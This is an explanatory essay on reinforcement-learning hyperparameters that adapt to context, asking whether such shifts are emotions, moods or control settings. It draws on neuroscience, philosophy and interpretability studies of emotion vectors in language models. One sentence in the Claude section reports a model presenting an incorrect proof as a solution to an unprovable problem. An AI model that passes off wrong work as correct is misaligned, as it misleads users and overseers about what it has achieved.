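# Context-adapted hyperparameters: moods, emotions or mere control settings?

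## What is a context-adapted hyperparameter, and why has it been called an emotion?

In machine learning, a hyperparameter is a quantity that governs how a system learns or chooses, as opposed to what it has learned. For example, a program that learns backgammon stores many numbers about which positions are good, and a hyperparameter sets how far a single lost game shifts those numbers. Engineers usually fix hyperparameters before the system runs, but some systems change them while running, in response to their recent history or situation. A hyperparameter that changes in this way is context-adapted. A robot might learn faster, or try more unusual actions, after a stretch in which things went worse than it had predicted.

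Since the late 1990s, some researchers have compared these shifts to the effects of neuromodulators, brain chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that change the way many neurons respond or learn. Several have also called the shifts emotions or moods. The comparison grew out of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Judging it requires understanding a few of that field's quantities.

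### Values, errors and choices

A reinforcement-learning agent keeps value estimates: numbers for how much reward it can expect from a given situation or action onward. Distant rewards count for less than near ones. If r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on, the value of a situation s is the expected sum

V(s) = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.5 the third reward counts for a quarter of its size; with γ at 0.99 it counts for 98%. OIST's *Chapter 9. Meta-Learning*, a course text from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, gives a rule of thumb: if the goal lies about n steps away, set γ to about 1 − 1/n. Looking further ahead has a price. As Schweighofer and Doya (2003), in *Meta-learning in Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out, long-range predictions are unreliable when the world is noisy or changing, and an animal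 that plans for next month still has to eat before it starves.

After each step the agent compares what it received with what it expected. The difference is the prediction error, δ:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward that arrived and s′ is the situation the agent has now reached. A positive δ means that things went better than expected. The agent then corrects its estimate by a fraction of the error:

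V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The fraction α is the learning rate. The agent's estimate is a weighted average of past outcomes, and α sets how quickly the older ones lose weight. An α of 0.1 averages over roughly the last ten outcomes, and an α of 0.5 over roughly the last two. The agent learns slowly if the rate is low, and its estimates fluctuate if the rate is high.

The agent also has to choose. If it always took the action with the highest estimate, it would never find out that some neglected action had been better all along, so most agents choose with some randomness. A common rule, softmax, gives each action a a probability that depends on its estimated value Q(a):

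P(a) = exp(Q(a)/T) / Σ exp(Q(b)/T)

The sum runs over all available actions b, and T is the temperature. At a low temperature the agent nearly always picks the action it rates highest; as the temperature rises, the actions become closer to equally likely. Many papers use the inverse temperature, β = 1/T, so a higher β means less randomness.

### Fixed, scheduled, adapted

The simplest practice is to choose fixed values for α, γ and T by trial and error. A scheduled hyperparameter changes on a preset timetable. Engineers commonly shrink the learning rate in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps so far, and lower the temperature as training goes on. A 1/t schedule makes the estimate an equally weighted average of everything the agent has seen, which works well in a stable world but fails badly when the world changes. If a food source dries up after 10,000 rewarding visits, the agent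 needs 10,000 empty visits before its estimate falls by half.

A context-adapted hyperparameter depends on what has happened, not just on how long the agent has been running. In *Modulating Reinforcement-Learning Parameters Using Agent Emotions*, a master's thesis from Chalmers University in Sweden, von Haugwitz (2012) states the basic idea, which is to raise the learning rate when the value estimates look inaccurate and lower it when predictions are good. Schweighofer and Doya proposed a more general method, in which the system makes small random changes to its own hyperparameters and shifts them in whichever direction brings more reward. The method introduced five more parameters, and Schweighofer and Doya asked whether those would also need a tuning mechanism.

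Any such scheme needs an internal quantity, the controlling variable, that tracks circumstances and sets the hyperparameter accordingly. The variable is distinct from the hyperparameter, much as a thermostat's reading is distinct from the position of the boiler valve. One controlling variable can set several hyperparameters at once, and two systems can have the same learning rate at some moment for different reasons. Someone who says that a robot's "fear" is its learning rate may mean either the learning rate itself or the variable that controls it.

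### Doya's proposal

The comparison with the brain began with a problem in robotics. Doya (1999) observed in *Metalearning, Neuromodulation and Emotion* that learning robots depended on human experts to tune their hyperparameters, which kept most of them in the laboratory, while even primitive animals adjust to unfamiliar surroundings without supervision. So brains presumably have some way of tuning their own learning, which Doya called metalearning. The neuromodulator systems were the obvious candidates because their cells, in the midbrain and brainstem, send fibres across nearly the whole brain, which suits them to adjusting a setting everywhere at once.

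Doya offered four hypotheses. Dopamine encodes the prediction error. Serotonin controls the discount factor, noradrenaline the inverse temperature, and acetylcholine the learning rate.

This maps four chemicals onto three hyperparameters and one signal, though people often cite it as a mapping onto four hyperparameters. The signal is the prediction error, which takes a new value with every outcome and records how far the last estimate missed. The discount factor, the temperature and the learning rate persist from one outcome to the next and determine what the agent does with its errors and estimates. The difference matters for the emotion claim because a brief response to a single event and a lasting change in how the agent handles all events may need different labels. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017), a survey of 52 papers, lists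 several systems in which a positive prediction error counts as happiness and a negative one as unhappiness. Whether or not they are right about happiness, those systems are not examples of a context-adapted hyperparameter.

The dopamine hypothesis has by far the most evidence behind it, and later work has questioned or changed other parts of Doya's mapping. Lee, Liebana and colleagues (2024), in *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation*, build on Doya's scheme but call it potentially too simple. They leave serotonin out of their agent because the evidence does not converge on one interpretation. The OIST chapter cites work from 2021 that connects serotonin with the learning rate instead. For noradrenaline, Lee and colleagues keep Doya's hyperparameter but reverse the direction. Doya's argument rested on short bursts of noradrenaline, which go with focused, less random choice,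 while they look at the slow background level, which goes with exploration. Mei, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the adaptive and continuous learning capabilities of artificial neural networks*, describe several neuromodulators converging on the same task, which does not fit a scheme of one chemical per setting. Engineers also continue to propose new mappings. In the memory system in *ZenBrain* (2026), noradrenaline drives the learning rate and dopamine drives exploration, neither of which is Doya's assignment.

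Lee and colleagues also explicitly distinguish the hyperparameter a neuromodulator sets from the feature of the situation it signals, which Doya's list does not do. On the theory they adopt, noradrenaline sets the temperature, which is the hyperparameter, and signals unexpected uncertainty, which is a controlling variable. Unexpected uncertainty is more variation than the current picture of the world can account for.

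Doya noted that neurobiologists had mostly studied emotions as "emergency programs" such as escaping and freezing, argued that their role in modulating learning was also highly important, and proposed considering emotion "as the metalearning system". Gros (2011), in *Emotional control*, made a similar move but explained the reasoning more explicitly. Clinical studies link emotions to the activity of the neuromodulatory system, so Gros calls the whole neuromodulatory control circuit "emotional control". On this view, an animal's moods are its operating modes, such as a focused mode that exploits what it knows and a distractible mode that explores.

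This argument is weak because it shows only that emotion and the tuning of learning share some chemistry. Dopamine is also involved in movement, but nobody concludes from this that emotions are movements. The shared chemistry is a good reason to look for a closer connection, which may be all Doya intended in a short conference abstract.

### How the emotion words got in

Doya listed chemicals but no particular emotions, which engineers supplied. Akiguchi and Maeda (2006), in *Emotion Behavior Learning System Based on Target Selection-Type Q-Learning*, built a model of neuromodulators into a simulated robot and used it to tune the learning parameters, with entertainment and nursing robots in mind. Shi, Wang and Zhang (2010), in *Artificial emotion model based on neuromodulators and Q-learning*, linked emotions to neurotransmitters and neuromodulators to hyperparameters. Moerland and colleagues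 report that in a 2012 system by Shi, joy corresponds to the prediction error, anger to the choice-randomness parameter, fear to the learning rate and relief to the discount factor.

The thesis by von Haugwitz, from the same year, starts from the same work by Doya but links emotions to hyperparameters differently. Its simulated agents gather food, rest and socialise, and each of their six emotions is represented by a number between 0 and 1. Anger raises the temperature, as one might expect after Shi, but fear lowers the discount factor and surprise lowers the learning rate.

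*Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)* (2025) continues the practice by adding variables for stress, boredom and confidence to PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. Stress multiplies the learning rate by 1 + λ·tanh(σ), where σ is the stress level and λ caps the increase, so that the agent can quickly unlearn behaviour that no longer works. Boredom makes the agent's actions more random, and confidence makes its updates more cautious.

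| Quantity | Doya | Shi's 2012 system | von Haugwitz | *EILS* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | dopamine | joy | none | none |
| Discount factor | serotonin | relief | fear (lowers it) | none |
| Choice randomness | noradrenaline | anger | anger (raises it) | boredom (raises it) |
| Learning rate | acetylcholine | fear | surprise (lowers it) | stress (raises it) |

In 2012 one system had fear set the learning rate and another had it set the discount factor. Both labels could be right, since real fear could make an animal learn quickly from a bad event and also care less about next week. But the difference does show that the labels came from the designers. Replacing "fear" with "relief" or "variable 3" would not have changed how either system behaved, and no measurement of the system could have shown the designers that they had picked the wrong word. The triggers vary as much as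 the effects. In the systems surveyed by Moerland and colleagues, fear arises from pain, from low energy far from home, from the worst outcome ever recorded for an action, or from a growing rate of punishment. Moerland and colleagues also found no case of one team reproducing another's emotional test scenario, so the competing labels have not been compared in a common test.

In the thesis, von Haugwitz first tried Akiguchi and Maeda's scheme for matching emotions to settings, then one taken directly from Doya. Neither gave satisfactory results, which von Haugwitz attributes to the thesis's own emotional model and an incomplete implementation. The final mapping is the one that worked. In the test, four agents shared a space where fires broke out at random. Over 20 runs, agents with emotion-modulated settings ended up slightly happier, as measured by the program's own happiness variable, than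 agents with fixed settings, but only after the fires had stopped. Von Haugwitz, Kitamura and Takashima (2012), in *Modulating reinforcement-learning parameters using agent emotions*, call the improvement marginal. The "fear" effect was also small. It lowered the discount factor from 0.3 to at most 0.1, so by the OIST rule a calm agent looks about 1.4 steps ahead and a terrified one about 1.1.

The strangest entry in the table is surprise lowering the learning rate, since a surprised animal would seem to have something to learn. Von Haugwitz's reason is sound, though. In that environment surprise followed failed actions, and actions failed for causes the agent could not control, such as a fire or a rival who got to the food first. Learning heavily from accidents would have spoiled estimates that were otherwise good. Lee and colleagues have a formula that makes sense of both cases:

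α = E / (E + A)

E is the uncertainty from the agent's own ignorance, which rises when the world has changed, and A is the uncertainty from noise. If E is three times A, the learning rate is 0.75; if A is three times E, it is 0.25. So a surprise should speed up learning when it is evidence of change and slow it down when it is evidence of noise, though the word "surprise" doesn't distinguish between the two.

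Williams and colleagues, by contrast, named the emotions only after training. Their 2015 study, which the survey singles out for praise, trained a navigation system with two internal nodes that adjusted its settings. The first node responded to progress and control, and made the robot drive faster. The second responded to pain and novelty, and made it drive slower. The team called them "happy" and "fear". These labels are better supported than Shi's or von Haugwitz's, because the pattern they describe came from training for useful behaviour rather than from a designer who already had an emotion in mind. But the researchers still chose the words, and "go" and "slow" would have described the robot's behaviour just as completely.

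### A foraging robot

A simple example is a robot that collects food from two sites and has no emotion words in its program. From experience, it values the better site at 1.0 and the poorer one at 0.5. Food arrives immediately or not at all, so the discount factor has no effect.

The robot has one controlling variable, m, which runs from 0 to 1. When an outcome falls well short of the estimate, m moves a tenth of the way towards 1; after any other outcome it moves a tenth of the way towards 0. One disappointment takes it from 0 to 0.1, which hardly matters. Ten in a row take it to about 0.65. It also fades slowly: from a value near 1, it takes about seven ordinary outcomes to fall by half. The variable sets two hyperparameters:

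α = 0.1 + 0.4m

T = 0.25 + 0.75m

As m goes from 0 to 1, then, the learning rate rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and the temperature from 0.25 to 1.

If the robot now visits the better site and finds nothing, the prediction error is 0 − 1.0 = −1.0, whatever m is. When m is 0, the robot corrects its estimate by a tenth of that error, and the site's estimated value falls to 0.9. When m is 1, it corrects by half the error, five times as much, and the value falls to 0.5.

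A change in temperature alters the robot's choices even without any new outcome. For two options, the softmax rule gives the probability of picking the better one as 1/(1 + exp(−d/T)), where d is the difference in value and T is the temperature. With the original values of 1.0 and 0.5, d is 0.5. The robot then picks the better site 88% of the time at a temperature of 0.25 and 62% of the time at a temperature of 1, though its estimates of the two sites have not changed.

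With both effects combined, the robot with m at 0 still chooses the better site 83% of the time after the empty visit, while the robot with m at 1 now values both sites at 0.5 and chooses between them at random. The change helps the second robot avoid wasted trips if the site has dried up, but if the empty visit was a fluke, the robot has discarded good information.

The variable m also does not record where the bad surprises happened. If they all happened at a third site, which the robot has since abandoned, m still raises the learning rate and the temperature for every site the robot visits, including those where it has never had a bad surprise.

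It is easy to describe this robot as shaken, jumpy or out of sorts. Whether that is more than a figure of speech depends on whether the robot's state is an emotion, a mood or only a control setting. Doya's wording would make it an emotion, or at least part of one. But people usually take an emotion to be about something in particular, as fear may be about a dog, and it is hard to say what m is about. Mood looks like a closer fit. In *Emotional Valence and the Free Energy Principle*, Joffily and Coricelli (2013) contrast emotion with an affective state that lacks a clear referent, changes slowly and lasts for some time. All of this is true of m, though philosophers tend to require more of a mood. The remaining possibility is that m is only a control setting. An autopilot changes its gains with airspeed, and Adam, a standard algorithm for training neural networks, adjusts its step sizes from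 recent history, but people do not ordinarily say that either has moods or emotions.

Arguments about these verdicts often conflate two questions. The first is whether the state plays an affective role, meaning that it does for the robot what an emotion or a mood does for an animal. The answer depends on what causes the state and what the state changes, and figures like 88% and 62% are relevant to it. The second is whether the robot feels anything. Gros separates the two questions, discussing only what emotions do and setting aside how they are experienced, and adds that it is unclear, even for people, why some adjustments of the brain's learning come with a feeling while others go unnoticed.

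## Are emotions about something, and can a global parameter be?

The usual way to tell an emotion from a mood is to ask what the state is about. A frightened person can normally say what they are afraid of, such as the loose tiger in an example from *Emotions, moods, and intentionality*. Philosophers call the tiger the particular object of the fear. A particular object can also be a fact. In PhilPapers' overview *objects and contents of emotions*, Sophia is relieved that there is milk in the fridge.

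Many philosophers hold that emotions also have formal objects. The formal object of fear is danger, the property a thing must have, or seem to have, for fear of it to make sense. The idea comes from Anthony Kenny, and Massin illustrates it with ordinary verbs, such as that people can clean only what is dirty and expect only what is still to come. A person may fear dogs, exams or a diagnosis, but to fear any of them is to take it as dangerous. If one child fears a dog and another delights in it, their emotions have the same particular object but different formal objects.

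Deigh notes in *Cognitivism in the Theory of Emotions* that it is commonly held that people can feel anxious or depressed without feeling that way about anything. But most theorists assume that fear and anger have particular objects, which is a problem for the foraging robot.

### Caused by a loss, but not about it

Suppose bad surprises at a third site have taken the robot's controlling variable, m, to 0.65, and the robot has since moved on. Its learning rate is now 0.36 and its temperature about 0.74, wherever it goes. It picks the better of its two remaining sites 66% of the time, compared with 88% when m is 0. One empty visit to that site would cut the site's estimate from 1.0 to 0.64, compared with 0.9 when m is 0. These numbers would be the same if the bad surprises had happened at a fourth site instead.

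The basic argument against calling m an emotion is that the change in m isn't about anything in particular. Losses at the third site caused the change, but it applies equally to everything the robot meets afterwards. Having a cause doesn't give the change an object, just as a hangover caused by too much wine isn't about wine.

The robot does store a low value estimate for the third site. That estimate and the raised m have little to do with each other once the robot has left, which is a reason not to treat them together as an emotion about the site. About twenty ordinary outcomes anywhere will bring m from 0.65 to below 0.1, while the estimate stays the same until the robot goes back. A robot with fixed hyperparameters would also have learned the low estimate.

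### Shargel's challenge

The argument assumes that emotions have particular objects. Shargel (2014), in *Emotions without objects*, denies this, at least for basic emotions such as happiness, anger and fear.

Shargel begins with the criterion that a mental state with a particular object must influence thought and behaviour in ways specific to that object. Shargel takes belief as the model. To predict what Jane will do, we need to know what she believes, not just that she believes something. A belief about a pen plays a special role in how someone deals with that pen. If it affected dealings with pens and pencils equally, there would be no reason to call it a belief about a pen. Likewise, if Will's fear is about a particular bear, it should affect his response to that bear in a way that it does not affect his responses to other dangerous things.

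The robot's m clearly fails this test. Shargel argues that human emotions fail it too, drawing on research into incidental emotions, which *Incidental Emotions and Hedonic Forecasting* defines as emotions unrelated to the decision at hand. The main evidence is the last of four studies by DeSteno, Petty and colleagues (2000), in *Beyond Valence in the Perception of Likelihood*. Participants described an event from their lives that had made them angry, sad or happy, and filled in a questionnaire to check that the emotion had returned. They then estimated how common various events were, such as how many of the 50,000 students at Ohio State would lose someone close to them in the next year, or how many of 20,000 drivers would be cut off sharply by another car that day. The order of the tasks made it plain that the emotion came from the memory and was irrelevant to the estimates.

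The results depended on participants' willingness to do mental work, measured by a personality scale. Among the less willing, sadness raised estimates of losses, anger raised estimates of offences and happiness raised estimates of benefits. The more willing participants tended to show the reverse, for example giving lower estimates of offences when they were angry.

Shargel's argument depends on that reversal. If people consulted their feelings only after deciding that the feelings were relevant, careful people would show no bias, or a small one in the usual direction. The reversal makes more sense if the emotion automatically biases every judgment of the right type, and careful people then overcorrect without knowing how large the bias was. On this account, when an emotion's effects are limited to one target, a separate, effortful correction has limited them, not the emotion itself. Shargel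 concludes that emotions are no more object-directed than moods.

But people do run from the spider and not from the desk it is sitting on. Shargel argues that fear strengthens a standing desire to avoid harm, and that this desire, together with beliefs about where the harm is, determines which way they run. Hunger is similarly a general state, even when someone claims to be hungry for ice cream. It strengthens a desire for ice cream that can exist without hunger. Shargel also thinks that a general effect is useful. The bodily changes in anger make aggressive acts more effective whoever the target is, so it makes sense for anger to favour aggression in general.

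Shargel also has to explain why people are so confident about what their emotions concern. He argues that this is partly because they name the object of whatever thought set the emotion off. If rumours of an escaped elephant frighten someone, the rumours are the cause, but the person imagined an elephant and so reports a fear of the elephant. By this rule the robot's state would have an object too, because a prediction error about the third site raised m. That would be an easy way to get an object, but Shargel does not think it gives even a person's emotion a real one.

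However, none of the experiment's questions concerned the object of a participant's anger. Someone who had described a fight with a brother, for example, estimated the number of rude drivers. So although the study could show that anger has general effects, it could not rule out a special effect on its object. Shargel considers a version of this objection, in which the general effects are side effects of an emotion that mainly concerns its object. Shargel replies that it is simpler to do without a third process, since a general influence and a correction already explain the findings, but admits that this doesn't decisively refute the objection. The reply also assumes that the two processes can explain how people judge the object itself, which the experiment did not measure.

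Even if Shargel is right, it does not follow that m is an emotion. In the experiment, anger inflated estimates of offences and sadness inflated estimates of losses, so each emotion acted on a particular type of event. Shargel leaves open whether this means that emotions are directed at general features such as danger. The robot's m is not selective in this way. With m at 1, an unexpected full meal at the poorer site raises the estimate for that site from 0.5 to 0.75 instead of 0.55, so good news counts five times as much, as bad news does. Shargel's argument removes the demand for a particular object, but m also seems to lack a formal object.

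### Blaming the room and the weather

Other experiments suggest that it matters a good deal what people take their feelings to be about. The best known are the two in *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*, which Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore published in 1983. The first put 61 undergraduates in a small, dark, soundproofed room. Schwarz and Clore (2003) recall in *Mood as Information* that they told some participants the room had made earlier students tense and depressed, told others it had made them elated, and told a control group nothing. Each participant then described a happy or sad event from their life in detail and rated their satisfaction with life as a whole. Sadness lowered the ratings less when participants could blame the room for it, and more when they believed the room should have cheered them up. Happy participants showed no such pattern.

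In the second experiment, interviewers telephoned 84 people, either on the first sunny days of spring or several days into a spell of rain. People called on sunny days reported being more satisfied with their lives. The difference disappeared when the interviewer, pretending to call from out of town, first asked about the weather.

Schwarz and Clore think people judge something partly by asking themselves how they feel about it, and stop using the feeling once they trace it to an irrelevant source. They also think people are less likely to mistake the source of an emotion than that of a mood, because the appraisal behind an emotion already identifies its source. Anger may affect unrelated judgments most after it has faded into an irritable mood with no link to whatever started it. Shargel disagrees, pointing out that DeSteno and colleagues set out to produce emotions and still found effects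 on unrelated judgments. But both teams produced the feelings in much the same way, by having people describe an event from their lives, though Schwarz and Clore called the results moods and DeSteno and colleagues called them emotions. Sadness and anger biased different estimates, so the states were more specific than "good" or "bad". That doesn't settle whether they were emotions or moods, since a gloomy mood and an irritable one might differ in the same way.

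The weather result is shaky, because a later study with a larger sample failed to reproduce it. Data Colada, a blog that scrutinises published research, found that extra noise did not explain the failure, because life-satisfaction scores varied slightly less in the replication than in the original. According to Data Colada, Schwarz replied that the 1983 study was about misattribution, not about weather or life satisfaction. Mood effects can also be small. In *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements*, researchers induced good and bad moods, but people's reports about their work and health hardly changed. The size of the original effects is therefore doubtful. There is better evidence that knowing a feeling's source can change its influence, since the careful participants in DeSteno's fourth study also adjusted their answers.

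*The Arithmetic of Emotion* describes further evidence that affect does not push every judgment the same way. In one experiment, people sat in either a pleasant or an unpleasant room. The unpleasant room lowered their ratings of their lives overall but raised their ratings of their own housing, perhaps because their own rooms looked better by comparison.

The original robot can't do anything like tracing a feeling to its source, because m keeps no record of where the bad surprises happened. An engineer could add this ability in two ways. The first design would keep the single m, log the site of each bad surprise and cancel m's effect at every other site. The second would give each site its own controlling variable. When everything works, the two robots behave alike. If the cancelling step fails, bad surprises at one site affect the first robot's behaviour at others, and if the step is too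 strong, the robot overcorrects. The second robot can make neither error. Since people make both, DeSteno's results fit the first design better, which gives Shargel some support. It is harder to settle by experiment whether "the emotion" should mean m alone or m together with the log. In ordinary life, someone who asks about a friend's anger usually wants to know what the friend is angry about, which is the kind of information the log holds.

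### A controlling variable for each site

The second design seems to give a parameter shift a particular object. Each site has its own m, which rises after bad surprises there and sets the learning rate for that site only. If the third site's m is at 1, an empty visit there moves its estimate by half the error, while an empty visit to any other site still moves that site's estimate by a tenth of the error. The design meets Shargel's criterion because you have to know which m has risen to predict the robot's behaviour.

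Temperature is harder to set separately for each site because it governs a comparison between options. Suppose the robot divides each site's value by that site's own temperature before comparing them. A site with an estimate of 1.0 and a temperature of 1 then has the same chance of being chosen as if its estimate were 0.25 at the usual temperature of 0.25. The higher temperature was meant to add randomness, but it penalizes that site instead. So only the learning rate remains a purely site-specific setting.

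Meeting the criterion is probably not enough for an emotion. Some standard training algorithms keep a separate step size for every weight in a neural network, and these step sizes have object-specific effects too. The formal object seems to be missing. Fear of a dog involves taking the dog to be dangerous, and a frightened person tends to see a threat in whatever it does. A raised learning rate at the third site, like the single m, instead makes the robot quicker to revise its estimate in either direction. If it represents anything about the site, it represents that the old estimate is out of date, which is closer to the content of surprise than of fear.

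A small change would bring the state closer to fear. The variable could raise the learning rate for bad outcomes at the site and leave it at 0.1 for good ones. If the site provides a meal worth 1 on half of all visits, its true value is 0.5, but with the variable held at 1, the estimate will hover around 0.17. The robot is then wrong about the site in a clear sense, because it treats the site as worse than it is. This state has a target and a negative slant, although the low value is still stored in the estimate and not in the variable that biases it.

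Something similar can happen in a language model. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026), seven models each wrote short passages about pairs of "zones" with meaningless names. The researchers then fed each model the same text again and added a positive or negative activation pattern to its internal computations while it processed the passages about one zone. They switched the pattern off before asking the model to choose a zone. In five of the seven models, the choice reliably shifted towards a zone with a positive pattern and away from one with a negative pattern, even though the text was identical in every condition.

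These effects are specific to an object and are either positive or negative. To find out what the valence was attached to, Berg and Kaiser rewrote the passages so that a person called Maya visited the zones. The effect on the model's own choice was about as large, with ratios between 0.99 and 1.08 in the three models they tested. The models' predictions for Sam, who had visited neither zone, moved at least as much as their own choices. They conclude that the induced state mainly turns into a value of the zone. In the robot's terms, that state is more like a value estimate than like m, because it marks the zone as good or bad without changing how the model deals with anything else.

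### Emotion vectors in Claude

In April 2026, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic published *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, a study of internal states with much richer content than any variable in the robot. They looked for representations of emotion in Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the company's language models. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character feels that emotion. They then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token (a word or part of a word). They averaged the activations across each emotion's stories, subtracted the average across all emotions, and removed patterns that also appeared in neutral text. This gave them one "emotion vector" per word. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026), by a separate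 team, reports similar results for two smaller models.

Sofroniew and colleagues wrote prompts in which only a number changed, to check that the vectors responded to meaning and not just to emotional words. In one, the number is the dose of Tylenol a user reports taking for back pain. According to Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), as the dose approached life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the model's reply and the "calm" vector less active. In another version, the user feels great, has no more pain and wants more of the drug. The "terrified" vector was more active at 8,000 mg than at 1,000 mg, although the user sounded just as cheerful. So the vector was responding to the danger of a particular dose, and danger is the formal object of fear.

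The vectors also affected the model's stated preferences. The researchers listed 64 activities, had the model choose between pairs of them and gave each activity an Elo score, the rating system used in chess. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to score low (−0.74). The researchers then added a vector to the model's activations while it read half of the activities, but not the others. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons would then win about 77% of them with "blissful" added and 15% with "hostile". Unlike a rise in m, this changed how some options ranked relative to others.

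It is less clear that these are emotions about the dose or the activity. The same vectors become active for characters in a story, for the user and for Claude's own replies, so an active "afraid" vector may be more like a reader's recognition that a scene is frightening than like fear. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, questions whether the vectors represent emotions at all. One hypothesis Peiris considers is that the model represents features of situations, such as how few options are left, and the emotion vectors pick these up only because people describe such situations in emotional language. For example, a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, was trying to prove something unprovable. Its "desperate" vector rose while it was stuck and fell when it settled on a trivial approach, and its "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors rose as it presented an incorrect proof.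 These changes fit a representation of having found a way forward at least as well as they fit relief. On both hypotheses the vectors represent something, either an emotion or a feature of the situation.

The vectors lack the persistence of m. Sofroniew and colleagues found them to be mostly "local": they track whichever emotion matters for the current or upcoming text. If Claude writes a story, they follow the character's emotions for as long as those are relevant. Context does carry over to some extent. When a user mentioned either a hard or a good period in a marriage and then described an anniversary party in identical words, the "happy" vector still differed during the description. But the researchers found no sign of a lasting state that belonged to Claude.

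They also searched directly for a lasting state. They generated dialogues in which a speaker had a given emotion but might hide it, discuss a neutral topic, write a story or talk about other people. Then they trained a classifier to identify which of fifteen emotions the speaker had from the model's activations. The classifier was right 39% of the time on neutral topics and 71% to 83% of the time in the other conditions, compared with about 7% for guessing. On ordinary documents, however, it responded weakly, and the passages that activated it most had little apparent emotional content. The researchers suspected that it had learned quirks of the training dialogues. They allow that a lasting state might exist in a form their method would miss, such as stored information about earlier text that the model can look up.

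According to *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025), emotional signals in language models remain detectable after hundreds of tokens. But a record that the model can consult is different from a setting that changes how it handles everything. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, make this difference their main objection to calling Claude's states functional emotions. In people, they argue, fear narrows attention and speeds up decisions for the length of an episode, whereas Claude's vectors influence the output much as any other feature of the context would. In the robot, by contrast, a rise in m does produce a sustained change in how it learns and chooses, but m has nothing like the content of the "afraid" vector.

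Engineers can add the missing persistence from outside. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) describes a language-model agent with an explicit affective variable that carries over from one turn of a conversation to the next. The variable's update rule is simple and of the same general kind as the rule for m. With this variable, the agent's affect followed a coherent course and recovered after hostile input. Affect did not recover in a version that recalculated it from scratch at every turn.

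## Does a parameter shift fit philosophers' accounts of mood?

If the foraging robot's controlling variable, m, has no object, mood is the obvious label to try next. People usually distinguish moods from emotions by how long they last and how diffuse they are. Duration is the weaker test. Grzankowski and Textor point out in *Moods* that someone can be low for weeks, including while asleep, and that a single affective experience is unlikely to last through all those nights. Diffuseness is harder to define but easy to recognise. To someone in a good mood, the coffee tastes sweeter, the old car looks smarter and annoying people are less of a bother. The robot's m fits both criteria well, since it outlasts the bad surprises that raised it and changes how the robot treats every site.

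But philosophers disagree about what makes a mood diffuse. Some think moods represent nothing. Others think a mood is a readiness to have certain emotions, and still others think it represents something very general or indefinite. Whether the robot's parameter shift counts as a mood depends on the account.

### Moods that represent nothing

Eric Lormand argued in 1985 that moods are not about anything. Price (2006), in *Affect Without Object*, explains Lormand's two arguments with a story. Annie comes home from work irritable, and when her colleague Bill phones about a problem at the office, she snaps at him and slams the phone down. The first argument is that her anger is about Bill's call, but her irritability began before the phone rang and isn't about the call or any other event. The second is that "She was angry with him for calling her at home" gives Annie's reason for snapping, while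 "She was in an irritable mood" gives no reason and only places her behaviour in a familiar pattern.

Both points apply to m. If the robot goes to its poorer site and someone asks why, the answer "m was high" explains the choice by a regularity but gives no reason in favour of going there.

Price thinks neither argument is decisive. A state can have content without having a particular object, like the judgement that it is raining. States with content can also explain behaviour without supplying a reason for it. If Annie agrees to a pay rise for Bill because she has just noticed a large spider marching towards her, seeing the spider explains her agreement but was not her reason for it. A further difficulty for the robot is that these arguments only describe what moods lack. A low battery also has no object and explains behaviour without giving a reason. Lormand's positive proposal is more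 demanding. As Grzankowski and Textor describe it, a mood is a disposition to activate negative beliefs and desires, or positive ones, and the robot's m favours neither kind.

The account of mood closest to a hyperparameter shift is in Sizer's doctoral thesis, *A Theory of Moods and Their Place in Our Science of Mind* (2000). Sizer argues that moods are biases in the mind's functional architecture, the basic operations such as memory and attention that work on thoughts of every kind. A bias at that level affects all of a person's thoughts, whatever they are about. Sizer's main argument for this view is that it explains why moods seem to have no object, without proposing an unusual object for them. The view also fits experiments in which mood affected memory, attention, problem-solving and how people categorize things.

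The robot's learning rate and temperature are machinery in this sense, and m changes them in the same way at every site. Sizer's definition could almost serve as a definition of a context-adapted hyperparameter. Sizer also holds that moods are "cognitively impenetrable", which roughly means that a person's beliefs and goals cannot change them through reasoning. Similarly, the robot cannot lower m by reasoning from what it learns about a particular site. The experiment in which people blamed a small, dark room for their sadness is compatible with Sizer's claim, because it showed that they stopped relying on the feeling, not that the feeling went away.

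Moods seem to be selective about content, which is a difficulty for Sizer. Price mentions evidence, though it is hard to interpret, that people in a mood more readily notice and remember information that matches it. A bias towards gloomy memories depends on what the memories are about. Sizer could reply that the brain stores each memory with a mark for how unpleasant it was, and that retrieval depends only on the mark. Even then, a bad mood would favour some memories over others, whereas m affects good and bad news alike. So m fits Sizer's definition better than an actual bad mood does, which suggests that the definition leaves something out.

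This account leaves out what sets a mood off. Wong (2016), in *The mood-emotion loop*, starts from a theory like Sizer's and adds a trigger. For Wong, mood is a mechanism that compares a person's physical and mental energy with what the surroundings demand, and biases thinking to keep the two in balance. The biases make some emotions more likely, and the bodily and behavioural effects of those emotions change the energy level that the mechanism monitors. Depressed people, for example, easily become sad about one thing after another, which deepens the depression.

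The robot has a small feedback loop of its own, in which a high m produces some of the disappointments that keep it high. Suppose the robot keeps visiting a site that provides a meal worth 1 on half of all visits, and a shortfall of more than 0.6 counts as a bad surprise. If m is held at 0, the robot's estimate stays fairly close to 0.5, and about one visit in ten is a bad surprise. Holding m at 1 instead makes the estimate swing widely, and bad surprises rise to one visit in five.

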